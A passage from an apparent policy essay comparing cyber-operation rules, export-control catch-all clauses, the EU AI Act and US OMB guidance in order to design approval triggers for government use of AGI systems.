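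The number of operations rose after the change. In C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019), a senior defence official said he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years on "less than two fingers". He said the military had conducted "many more" since mid-August 2018, but declined to say how many. PPD-20 lasted less than six years, so his count must include operations under earlier rules. US Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That figure is not comparable with the official's count, because the command also runs defensive missions on allies' networks and its director did not break the total down.

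Neither Rounds nor the defence official gave approval times, so the gain in speed is hard to judge. So is how much of the increase came from dropping the effect standard, because Congress widened the military's authority in the same month and the cyber force was growing more experienced. But a process that permitted at most one operation in eight years was close to a ban. One president created it by directive, and the next removed it the same way. A later president could remove an AGI trigger that stopped nearly everything just as easily, unless it was in a statute.

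Borghard and Lonergan, in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, thought the fears of escalation were probably overblown. Cyber weapons usually have to fit a particular target, so a country that is attacked may have no suitable reply ready. To manage the remaining risk, they recommended standing rules of engagement that would include other departments' concerns in advance, so that commanders would not have to argue over each operation. Such rules would work well for recurring concerns, but they would not help with Healey's example of the unknown negotiation, which only someone in another department could have pointed out at the time.

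### Later tests of cyber operations

The duty to notify Congress of certain military cyber operations also depends on forecasts of their effects. Chesney explains that the duty began in 2017 and covered operations meant to have effects abroad, outside places where US forces were in hostilities. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, adds further conditions. For example, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours if an operation had a medium or high probability of "political retaliation" or of unintended detection. The estimate of retaliation comes from the operation's own planning document, so Congress may not be notified if the planners underestimate that risk.

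The same law also covers operations that "result in" medium or high collateral effects. Congress could include this outcome test because it receives the notice after the operation. A state could likewise require a later review of any AGI use that caused more harm than forecast.

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (August 2026) allows vetted American companies to hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Every operation needs written approval, so the effect standard limits which operations can be approved rather than determining which need approval. The programme's two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, may not approve an operation that is "likely" to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The public text names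 nobody who can approve such an operation.

| | Effects covered | Required likelihood | Who makes the forecast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 (2012) | Death, retaliation, property damage, harm to foreign policy or the US economy | "Reasonably likely" | Head of the department that wants to act | The president must approve |
| Notice rule in Title 10 | Collateral effects, retaliation, detection, intelligence gain or loss | "Medium or high" | For retaliation, the operation's planners | Congress hears within 48 hours afterwards |
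| Memorandum on private companies (2026) | Death, serious injury, use of force or armed attack | "Likely" | The programme's two directors | The directors may not approve |

The memorandum improves on PPD-20 in one respect by requiring a company to tell the government immediately if it comes to believe that an approved operation "may" cause one of these outcomes. "May" is a lower threshold than "likely", so the warning should come before the operation is clearly dangerous. An AGI trigger needs a similar reporting duty, since a forecast can be badly wrong two months after it is made.

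The memorandum is less clear about joint consent. Each director can approve operations by their own department's personnel "after coordination with" the other, which could mean anything from obtaining the other's consent to simply informing them. Another clause requires both directors to review every operation and approve it in writing. The White House gave the directors 60 days to write the detailed procedures, and CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said at the outset that the text lacked details that would "make or break the effort".

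### What "significant political effect" leaves open

None of these tests covers effects on domestic politics, where the misuse of a state's AGI system would matter most. A test of "significant political effect" would cover them, but people who agree on every fact and forecast could still disagree about whether a request meets it.

Suppose an interior ministry asks the system to halve the number of polling stations in a region as cheaply as possible. The region has 500,000 registered voters, and the opposition won it last time by 8,000 votes. Everyone accepts that the plan would cut turnout by 4 percentage points, or 20,000 votes, and that the opposition would have received 80 per cent of those votes. The opposition would lose 16,000 votes and the governing party 4,000, so the opposition's 8,000-vote lead would become a 4,000-vote defeat. But if officials drew up the plan by hand, it would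 cut turnout by 3 points, and the opposition would still lose, by 1,000 votes.

The effect therefore depends on the baseline. The AGI system's plan changes the winner compared with keeping the existing stations, but only the margin compared with the officials' plan. With the officials' plan as the baseline, the ministry could truthfully say that using AGI made no difference to who won. Keeping the existing stations seems the better baseline for an approval trigger, because the other assumes that officials would have carried out the plan by hand, and multi-party approval is meant to replace their chance to refuse. However, this baseline will also send more ordinary reforms to the panel.

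The phrase also leaves the direction of the effect open. If only harmful effects count, the government will describe its plan as an improvement, and the panel will have to judge whether the plan is good before it can decide whether the request needs approval. If effects in both directions count, a campaign to help disabled people vote needs approval too. If only effects that favour the current government count, an intelligence chief could use the system against the president without approval. A safer test would be whether the effect favours whoever requested or directed the use.

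Whether a use meets the standard can also depend on the period over which its effects are measured. Closing polling stations has no electoral effect this year if the next election is three years away. Over ten years, almost any reform of schools or taxes will change some votes. A system that shortlists junior judges might have no visible political effect for fifteen years, until some of them reach the highest court.

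Drafters also have to specify whose politics the standard covers. A president could use the system to defeat a rival inside the governing party, which would leave the balance between the parties unchanged. A plan that decides a mayoral race is significant to the city but perhaps not to the country. The capture of Nicolás Maduro transformed Venezuelan politics, and a trigger that covered only domestic effects would have missed it.

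### A tighter version

Drafters could settle most of these questions in the text. One possible version reads:

> A use needs approval if, compared with leaving things as they are, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that within five years it will:
>
> (a) change who wins a national or regional election, or delay one;
>
> (b) remove a judge, legislator or senior official, or stop one from doing the job;
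>
> (c) prevent journalists, parties or protesters from lawfully opposing the government; or
>
> (d) put soldiers or police under the control of fewer people.
>
> An effect does not count if it arises only because voters like or dislike a lawful policy that the government carries out openly.

The classifier would also have to record whether the use singles out people for their political role or opinions, whether the government would keep it secret, whether the requester stands to gain, how close the next election is, whether anyone could reverse the effect before then, and what similar requests the government has made in the past year. An auditor can check most of these against the request and the logs.

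This version would send the polling-station plan to the panel, because the plan would probably change the winner. It would not send a project to shorten hospital waiting times, even if grateful voters re-elected the government. But the exception for open policies would also exempt a cash payment to every pensioner a month before the vote, which many people would call an abuse. The shortlist of junior judges falls outside the five-year limit. Extending the limit to fifteen years would include the shortlist, but would mean relying on forecasts that deserve very little trust.

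Someone must still decide which requests meet the standard. PPD-20 left this to the department that wanted to act, which is the arrangement most worth avoiding. It would be better for each approver to make a separate forecast, and to require approval if any forecast reaches the threshold. If three approvers put the chance at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 per cent, the average is below the 1 per cent threshold, but the third forecast would still send the request to the panel. An alarmist approver could send the panel far too many requests, so the drafters might limit how often one approver could trigger a review alone.

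Each approver should also sign a numerical forecast. After a disaster, a signed estimate of 0.2 per cent would be harder to explain away than "not significant". Chesney makes a similar point about covert action. In 1974 Congress began to require the president's personal approval in place of deniable arrangements, which gave administrations a selfish reason to screen out bad ideas.

### How far better forecasting helps

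AI forecasters have improved quickly. Forecasting accuracy is often measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on the benchmark ForecastBench, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, scored 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark.

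Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with how people forecast at one point in time. That is a fair criticism of the ranking but matters little for an approval trigger. Even if the best people are still slightly ahead, only a model can forecast the effects of millions of requests a day. It could pass the riskiest few hundred to human forecasters, who might not need to be political specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

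Benchmarks are much less informative about the small probabilities that matter most here. Suppose the true chance of a serious effect is 5 per cent and a model estimates it at 0.5 per cent. The error adds (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002, to the model's expected Brier score for that question, which is a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. But if multi-party approval is required at 5 per cent, the error would let the request go ahead without it. A model could top a leaderboard and still make this mistake regularly.

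Many benchmark questions also come with a market price to help the forecaster. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. No market would exist on whether a confidential police project will weaken the opposition, so the forecaster would have to work from the facts in the request, many of them supplied by the ministry.

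Scoring the forecasts poses a deeper difficulty. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities for political events from experts, a forecasting community and several AI systems, and observers can score these once they know whether each event happened. An approval trigger requires a forecast of how much a use would change the probability of an event. A model might give the government a 52 per cent chance of re-election without the use and 55 per cent with it. Observers will see only one of these cases, and the election result would not show whether the true difference was three points or none.

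If the panel refuses a request because of a high forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, so an overcautious forecaster may never be corrected. Forecasts that are too low can be detected, but slowly. Suppose auditors follow up 100 approved or unreviewed requests, each with a forecast of 0.5 per cent, and find no serious effects. The chance of this result would be 61 per cent if the forecasts were right, and still 13 per cent if the real risk were four times as high. With 2,000 requests, they would expect 10 serious effects if the forecasts were right and 40 if the risk were four times as high. They could easily tell these apart, but only after the country had suffered the effects.

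## Catch-all clauses in export controls

For about 35 years, export-control officials have combined lists with forecasts by using catch-all clauses, which extend controls to unlisted items based on their expected use or effect. These forecasts are narrower than predicting a "significant political effect", because an official usually has to judge only what one buyer will do with one shipment.

### Goods that no list can name

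Controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, start from long technical lists. The EU's list covers fermenters that can grow dangerous microbes, but only if they hold at least 20 litres, so somebody making a biological weapon could buy several 15-litre ones instead. They would also need pumps, pipes and laptops, which drafters could not list without controlling much of the world's trade.

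In December 1990 the US government responded to this problem with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which put 50 chemicals under worldwide control and required licences for exports that might be related to weapons development. *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech by a Commerce Department official, also gives a commercial reason for the controls. After the Cold War the United States was lifting restrictions so that its industries could compete abroad, and it wanted to offset the added risk that weapons would spread. A catch-all clause can therefore allow a shorter list. Drafters of an AGI trigger could leave the detective's transcription software out of their entry on criminal investigations if a catch-all clause would still cover a dangerous use of it.

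Other governments adopted the idea. The EU put a catch-all clause in its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994 and kept one in the 2009 and 2021 versions. The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, who coordinate their controls on missile exports, sponsored a workshop on such clauses in 1998. Britain kept the EU's weapons clause in its own law after Brexit.

### Four European clauses

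The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires an authorisation to export anything on its main list, Annex I. Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 can extend this requirement to unlisted goods.

Article 4 covers goods for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that could deliver them, wherever the buyer is. It also covers goods for a military end use if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo, and parts for weapons that were illegally exported from the EU. "Military end use" means only building the goods into military equipment, or using them to develop, make or maintain such equipment. A laptop that an embargoed army uses to plan its campaigns would seem to fall outside this definition, much as general-purpose advice falls outside most lists of AI uses.

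Article 5 comes closest to the misuse that would worry the approvers of an AGI project. It applies to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) contain no exhaustive list of products, so exporters have to find out enough about their customers to judge for themselves, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The firm adds that the United States has no equivalent clause.

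The regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data. A general-purpose AGI system would probably not meet this definition, even if a police force used it only for such surveillance. An approval trigger should therefore be based on what the system is doing, regardless of what its developers designed it for.

Article 9 lets each member state control further goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Germany has used it to write its own list, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) reproduces. The list includes fermenters of 10 litres or more for Iran or North Korea, certain radio base stations for Sudan or South Sudan, and monitoring centres for intercepting communications. Article 10 lets other member states rely on such a list. If Germany lists an item, the Polish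 authority can require an authorisation for it, even if Poland has no list of its own, by informing a Polish exporter that the item may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

### Knowledge, suspicion and notice

American catch-all clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau's *Control Policy* (2024) sets out separate clauses for nuclear activities, missiles and drones, chemical and biological weapons, military users, and supercomputers, among others. Some are broader for countries that the United States trusts less. As of March 2024, the clause on military end uses covered every item under the regulations going to Russia or Belarus, but only items on a supplementary list going to China.

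Both systems impose duties on an exporter according to what the exporter knows or has heard from the authorities:

| Exporter's position | Under EU law | Under the main US weapons clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the goods are for a covered use | Must tell the authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation | Needs a licence |
| Has grounds for suspicion | Needs an authorisation only if the member state has adopted this rule | Needs a licence if the grounds amount to "reason to know" |
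| Hears from the authority that the goods may be for a covered use | Needs an authorisation | Needs a licence |

The American definition of knowledge, set out in the Bureau's text, includes "reason to know". It covers awareness that something is highly probable as well as positive knowledge, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter therefore cannot escape the duty by choosing not to ask what a customer wants.

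The missile clause also requires a licence when an exporter knows that goods will go into a rocket or drone project in certain countries but cannot find out the range or payload. This settles in advance what happens when the facts are unclear, which published plans for AGI mostly leave open.

Unlike the knowledge test, notice from the authority can apply to an exporter who suspects nothing. Under the nuclear clause, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, notice can be given when there is an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use the goods for a listed activity or divert them to one. Only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration can give a specific notice or direct that one be given, and must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. The Bureau can also notify all exporters at once by amending the regulations. If goods are already on their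 way when the exporter receives the notice, they can go no further without a licence. An exporter who knows about a nuclear use needs a licence even without notice.

### Following a fermenter through the process

Suppose an Austrian company makes 15-litre fermenters, and a trading firm in a country under no embargo orders six of them, supposedly to make yoghurt. They are too small for the EU's list, and the German entry for fermenters applies only to Iran and North Korea. The company can ship them unless one of the catch-all clauses applies.

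The company then finds that the buyer has never sold food and does not want anyone to install the equipment or train its staff. These are grounds for suspicion, and Austrian law requires the company to get an authorisation if it suspects a use that Article 4 covers. Germany has not adopted this rule, so it would not apply to a German competitor with the same doubts. The competitor might still have to report the order, because German Customs guidance groups exporters who are aware that a weapons use is "merely possible" with those who know that the buyer intends one.

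If the buyer's engineer mentions in an email that the fermenters are for a weapons laboratory, the company knows about the weapons use and must tell the Austrian authority before going ahead. If the company has noticed nothing, but an intelligence service has watched the trading firm supply a weapons programme for years, the authority can inform the company that the fermenters may be for a weapons use. The company then needs an authorisation.

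The company's application has to identify the end user, the destination and the end use, normally with an end-use statement. Before approving the sale, the authority must check whether another member state has refused an "essentially identical" one, meaning a sale of goods with much the same specifications to the same end user or consignee. If so, it must consult that state, which has ten working days to say whether the two sales match. Austria can still approve the sale, but has to explain its decision to the other member states and the European Commission. It must also notify them if it refuses.

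This makes it harder for a buyer to try one country after another until one agrees. But the check is for the same end user or consignee, so a buyer who sets up a new company and uses its name throughout may avoid a match.

### How often governments use the clauses

According to the European Commission, EU governments reported 487 refusals of dual-use exports in 2024 and issued 18,549 individual licences, which each cover one exporter and one end user. That is about one refusal for every 38 such licences, although some refusals may have concerned other types of authorisation. The Commission put the value of the refused exports at €0.2 billion, or 0.01 per cent of the value of all goods exported from the EU that year.

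Catch-all clauses account for only some of this activity. Individual and general authorisations together made up 44 per cent of the value that governments authorised. The European Commission puts 8 per cent of that portion, or about 3.5 per cent of all authorised value, in a category of "other" and unlisted goods. The share of unlisted goods within these two types must be lower, because the category also includes listed goods that fit nowhere else. Another 47 per cent of the total came under global authorisations, which let one exporter make many shipments, and the Commission has no precise breakdown of these by type of item.

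The low figures could mean that catch-all clauses rarely matter, or that they work mainly by making companies cautious. A company that notices a warning sign and turns down the order never appears in the statistics, and neither does one that should have noticed but did not. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons left the same uncertainty, since nobody had used its senior review after seven years. An AGI project could reduce this uncertainty by recording requests that officials withdrew or changed after a warning, as well as those that the panel refused.

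### One regulation, applied in 27 ways

Member states can choose whether to adopt the rules on suspicion. As of May 2026, 15 of the 27 had fully adopted the suspicion rule for weapons and military uses, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Belgium had adopted it for Flanders and Wallonia, and 11 states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had not adopted it. Nine states had fully adopted the equivalent rule for cyber-surveillance, and Belgium had again adopted it for two regions.

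States without these rules may still have strict controls. Germany, France and the Netherlands are among the 19 that have adopted their own controls under Article 9, and Germany's entry for monitoring centres applies even if the exporter suspects nothing. But Cyprus, Greece, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia have adopted no Article 9 controls and neither of the two suspicion rules, so their catch-all clauses depend on what exporters know and on notices from the authorities.

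The same suspicion can create different duties in different EU countries. In Italy, a broker who arranges a sale between countries outside the EU and suspects a covered use needs an authorisation. In Spain, the broker must notify the authority, which decides whether one is needed.

These legal differences do not show how differently the states would decide the same case, because a state with no suspicion rule could make up for it by sending many notices. But they give a buyer reasons to prefer one country to another. If every ministry could choose its own version of an AGI trigger, a government would have similar reasons to send its riskiest requests through the ministry with the weakest version.

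### The 50 per cent rule and remote access to chips

American exporters need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A listed company could avoid this restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. The rule can therefore cover a subsidiary that officials have never heard of. But exporters have to trace who owns their customers, and a parent company can escape the rule by reducing its stake to 49 per cent.

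The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. The Bureau's notice gives no security reason, and American law let the Bureau act without first seeking public comment. A government that can suspend a catch-all clause this easily can use it as a bargaining chip. That may be reasonable in export policy, but in an AGI project the government would be suspending a limit on itself.

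A newer American rule covers the use of AI chips after export. Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, but they could rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

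The rule also defines "significant". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The measure is based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it calculates with. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a customer might still rent from several unconnected ones and stay below the limit at each.

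The most useful part of this rule for an AGI trigger is that it covers later changes in use. A data centre that at first serves only permitted customers needs a licence if it later starts providing significant computing power to restricted ones, even if its owner had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Under a similar AGI rule, a health ministry with permission to use a system on patient records would need new approval if the police began to use it, even if nothing new had been installed.

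### What an AGI trigger could borrow

The power to notify addresses one of the main complaints about lists, that they take years to amend. If an approver learned that a president's office was using AGI to plan the postponement of an election, the approver could send a notice that the project needed approval, and the system would stop work on it until the panel had voted. Because the notice covers only one project, the approver would not have to define a category of "political strategy" that excluded ordinary speeches. But the approvers have to know that the project exists. Export authorities can learn about buyers from intelligence services, customs officers and other governments, and an AGI panel would need its own access to the logs.

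The European rule on what exporters know would also transfer well. A company that knows of a weapons use must report it, and the authority decides whether the export needs authorisation. A similar rule could require a ministry to report the facts about a project and let someone else classify it. Under PPD-20, by contrast, the department that wanted to act classified its own operation. The duty should cover what the minister knows, because the junior official who enters the request may not know its purpose. A rule modelled on the American missile clause would require approval for any sensitive request whose purpose the ministry could not or would not explain.

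American exporters also work from published warning signs, or "red flags", such as a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business. Licensing officials applying the nuclear clause similarly ask whether the goods suit the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. Both questions work for AGI requests. An agriculture ministry has little reason to ask for journalists' travel records, and a study of waiting times does not need patients' names. Software could check every request for such mismatches and hold the suspicious ones until someone explained them. Ministries would learn to avoid published signs, so the approvers might keep some secret.

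End-use statements could work better for AGI than for exports. Once a fermenter has left Austria, checking what the buyer does with it may require an inspector or a spy. An AGI system that runs on the state's own servers can compare a project's signed purpose with the databases the system opens and the questions people ask it. It cannot check how people use the results outside the system. If a ministry obtains a list of opposition donors for a study of campaign finance, the logs will not show whether the police later use a printed copy.

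A register of refusals would stop ministries from resubmitting a rejected project elsewhere. But the EU's test for a matching transaction would need to change, because a government can move a project to another agency at least as easily as a buyer can set up a new company. The register should match requests by the data they use and the people they target, whoever submits them.

### When the state is also the user

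Export controls work partly because the exporter and the licensing authority are separate. A company that wants to make a sale cannot dismiss the officials who decide whether to allow it. But in a state-run AGI project, the president may be able to direct both the ministry that makes a request and the office that classifies it.

Export law is often not meant to restrain the state. The European Union requires authorisation for some technical assistance to people abroad, but exempts assistance that a member state's authorities give as part of their official tasks, as well as assistance for that state's armed forces. These exemptions make sense in a law about private exporters, but in an AGI trigger they would cover almost every use the drafters were worried about. The same regulation requires licensing authorities to consider national foreign and security policy. Licensing officials who help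 the government carry out its policy are therefore doing their job properly, whereas an AGI approver sometimes has to obstruct that policy.

If the president controls the notifying official, the notices that matter most will never be sent. Duties triggered by knowledge or suspicion do not depend on that official, but they are much harder for a civil servant to meet than for a company. A civil servant who reports a minister may lose their career, where a company reporting a strange customer may lose only one sale, and the report would go to the minister's colleagues. The American principle that the authority's silence does not excuse an exporter is worth copying, but it is useful only if an independent prosecutor or court can enforce it against the ministry.

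Officials in different countries also agree less about what counts as misuse at home. They can usually agree on what the weapons clauses are for, because hardly any government openly defends making nerve gas. "Internal repression" is more contentious, and under Article 5, European officials have to recognise it in other governments. Officials applying the same term to their own government would have to accuse their employer of planning repression.

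One procedure in EU law gives outsiders a veto. If a company applies to one member state to export listed goods that are in another, the second state generally has ten working days to object, and its objection is binding. The exceptions are mainly for trusted destinations. The veto works because the first state cannot dismiss the second state's officials. A country running an AGI project alone could give similar powers to judges and opposition legislators, and an international project could give them to each member government. But the EU procedure treats silence as consent, which a ministry could exploit by submitting 500 complicated requests just before a holiday. For uses that nobody could undo, an AGI project should treat silence as a refusal.

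## Combining lists, thresholds and open standards

An export catch-all clause combines a list with a forecast, and either one can make a shipment subject to export controls. Drafters can also require a case to meet both tests, or use one test to make exceptions to the other. European and American law has working examples of these combinations, each with its own weakness.

### "Either" and "both"

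Suppose a list trigger misses 30 per cent of the dangerous requests that an AGI system receives, an effect standard misses 40 per cent, and the two tests err independently. If a request needs approval when it meets either test, a dangerous request is missed only when both tests miss it, which happens in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 per cent of cases. If a request needs approval only when it meets both tests, a dangerous request is missed when either test misses it, and the share missed rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58 per cent.

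False alarms move the other way. If the list wrongly catches 5 per cent of harmless requests and the standard 10 per cent, "either" catches 14.5 per cent of them and "both" only 0.5 per cent. For 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, the results are:

| Trigger | Dangerous requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests caught (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 70 | 495 |
| Effect standard alone | 60 | 990 |
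| Either | 88 | About 1,436 |
| Both | 42 | About 50 |

Moving from "both" to "either" catches 46 more dangerous requests but adds about 1,386 needless reviews, or about 30 for each extra request caught. Those reviews are well worth doing if a missed request could help someone seize power, but not if it would cause a minor breach of privacy.

Drafters can also use both "and" and "or" in the same trigger. A surveillance entry that applied only when more than 1,000 people were involved would exempt the detective who wants one interview transcribed. But it would also exempt a search for compromising material on nine constitutional judges, so the drafters would need to add "or any search aimed at judges, legislators or journalists".

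### A list with a filter: the EU's AI Act

For most sensitive uses of AI, the EU's AI Act applies a "both" test. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify for this exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment a person will make. But a listed system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them using personal data, always counts as high-risk.

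The interior ministry's search for benefit fraud shows why the profiling rule matters. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The ministry could argue that its search is only a preparatory task because it produces a list of names for human investigators. That argument would probably fail, because matching tax records with phone locations to judge who may be cheating is profiling. Without the profiling rule, the argument would have a fair chance of succeeding.

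The list also has gaps. It includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so it would cover the tailored messages to ten million voters. It excludes systems whose output people do not encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign, so it would probably miss the plan for closing polling stations. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but adding a ninth area would need new legislation. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A high-risk label brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight, but it does not require a vote by several parties.

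The provider, usually the company that developed the system, applies the filter itself. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that legislators kept it but reduced the information required. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and lets national authorities ask for the provider's assessment. An AGI project could copy this by giving the approvers a register of every listed request that a classifier released. If the classifier kept only the requests it had caught, the approvers would not know where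 to look for mistakes.

Nobody yet knows how well the filter works. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The technical standards that companies needed were late, as were the national authorities, and the Commission had missed its February deadline for guidelines on the filter. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments mostly just delayed them. An AGI project would share one cause of the delay, because a filter that depends on a phrase like "significant risk" is hard to apply until somebody has explained the phrase.

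The same amending law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Because either condition is enough, the ban handles general-purpose systems better than the EU's export rules do: a developer cannot avoid it just by saying that it designed the system for something else.

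### A standard with presumed cases: US guidance on "high-impact" AI

American guidance on the government's own use of AI begins with a standard and adds a list. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the current version, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as civil rights, access to public services, safety or critical infrastructure. It then lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including forecasting crime, detecting benefit fraud and limiting the reach of protected speech.

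An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can later overrule the decision. The agency must publish a summary of each such determination. A use outside the 15 categories is still high-impact if it meets the definition. The presumption settles typical cases quickly and requires officials to justify exceptions. The EU similarly presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk.

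Presumptions also limit the harm when a government shortens the list. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the memo with its 2024 predecessor, to which Friedler contributed while working in the Biden White House. They find a surprising amount of continuity, but the new list omits election integrity and a wide range of uses in education. Under a pure list trigger, those uses would no longer be controlled. Under the memo, they are still subject to the definition, though the list no longer prompts officials to treat them as high-impact.

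The weak point is the phrase "principal basis". It appears in both the definition and the sentence introducing the presumed categories, so the presumption applies only if a use belongs to a category and also passes this test. Employment decisions are on OMB's list. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, used the phrase to exempt most AI in federal hiring from the extra safeguards, Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*. OPM reasoned that a system's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the system's work.

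OMB says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM answers that oversight alone does not exempt a use, but that an independent review gives the decision its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job. OPM's reading is reasonable if the official repeats the tool's work. But an official with 400 applications and a ranked list will probably read ten of them closely, in which case the system has in effect rejected the other 390.

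Agencies have rarely applied the high-impact label. The government's inventory for 2025 contained 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported nearly 450 uses and classed two as high-impact after downgrading several others, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Many of its uses may be trivial, so the count alone does not prove misclassification. But Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes agencies for applying the label inconsistently, as one would expect when each agency interprets the standard for itself.

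An AI use labeled high-impact needs testing, an impact assessment and monitoring. A reviewer from the same agency comments on the assessment, and one official signs to accept the risk. The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Intelligence agencies are exempt altogether.

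The Department of Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including a ban on improper large-scale surveillance (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The directive took effect in September 2026, the same month that the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that they need no independent review or notice to Congress and never expire. Such a waiver power cancels a multi-party requirement, because one official can do alone what the trigger was supposed to reserve for several. If an AGI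 project needs waivers, the same approvers should decide whether to grant them, each for a fixed period.

### Presumed cases in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a similar design to companies as well as public bodies. Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the impact of its data processing in advance if the processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three cases that always require an assessment: extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Unlike an American agency, the organisation cannot argue that these cases are exempt. National regulators must publish lists of further cases and may also publish lists of processing that needs no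 assessment.

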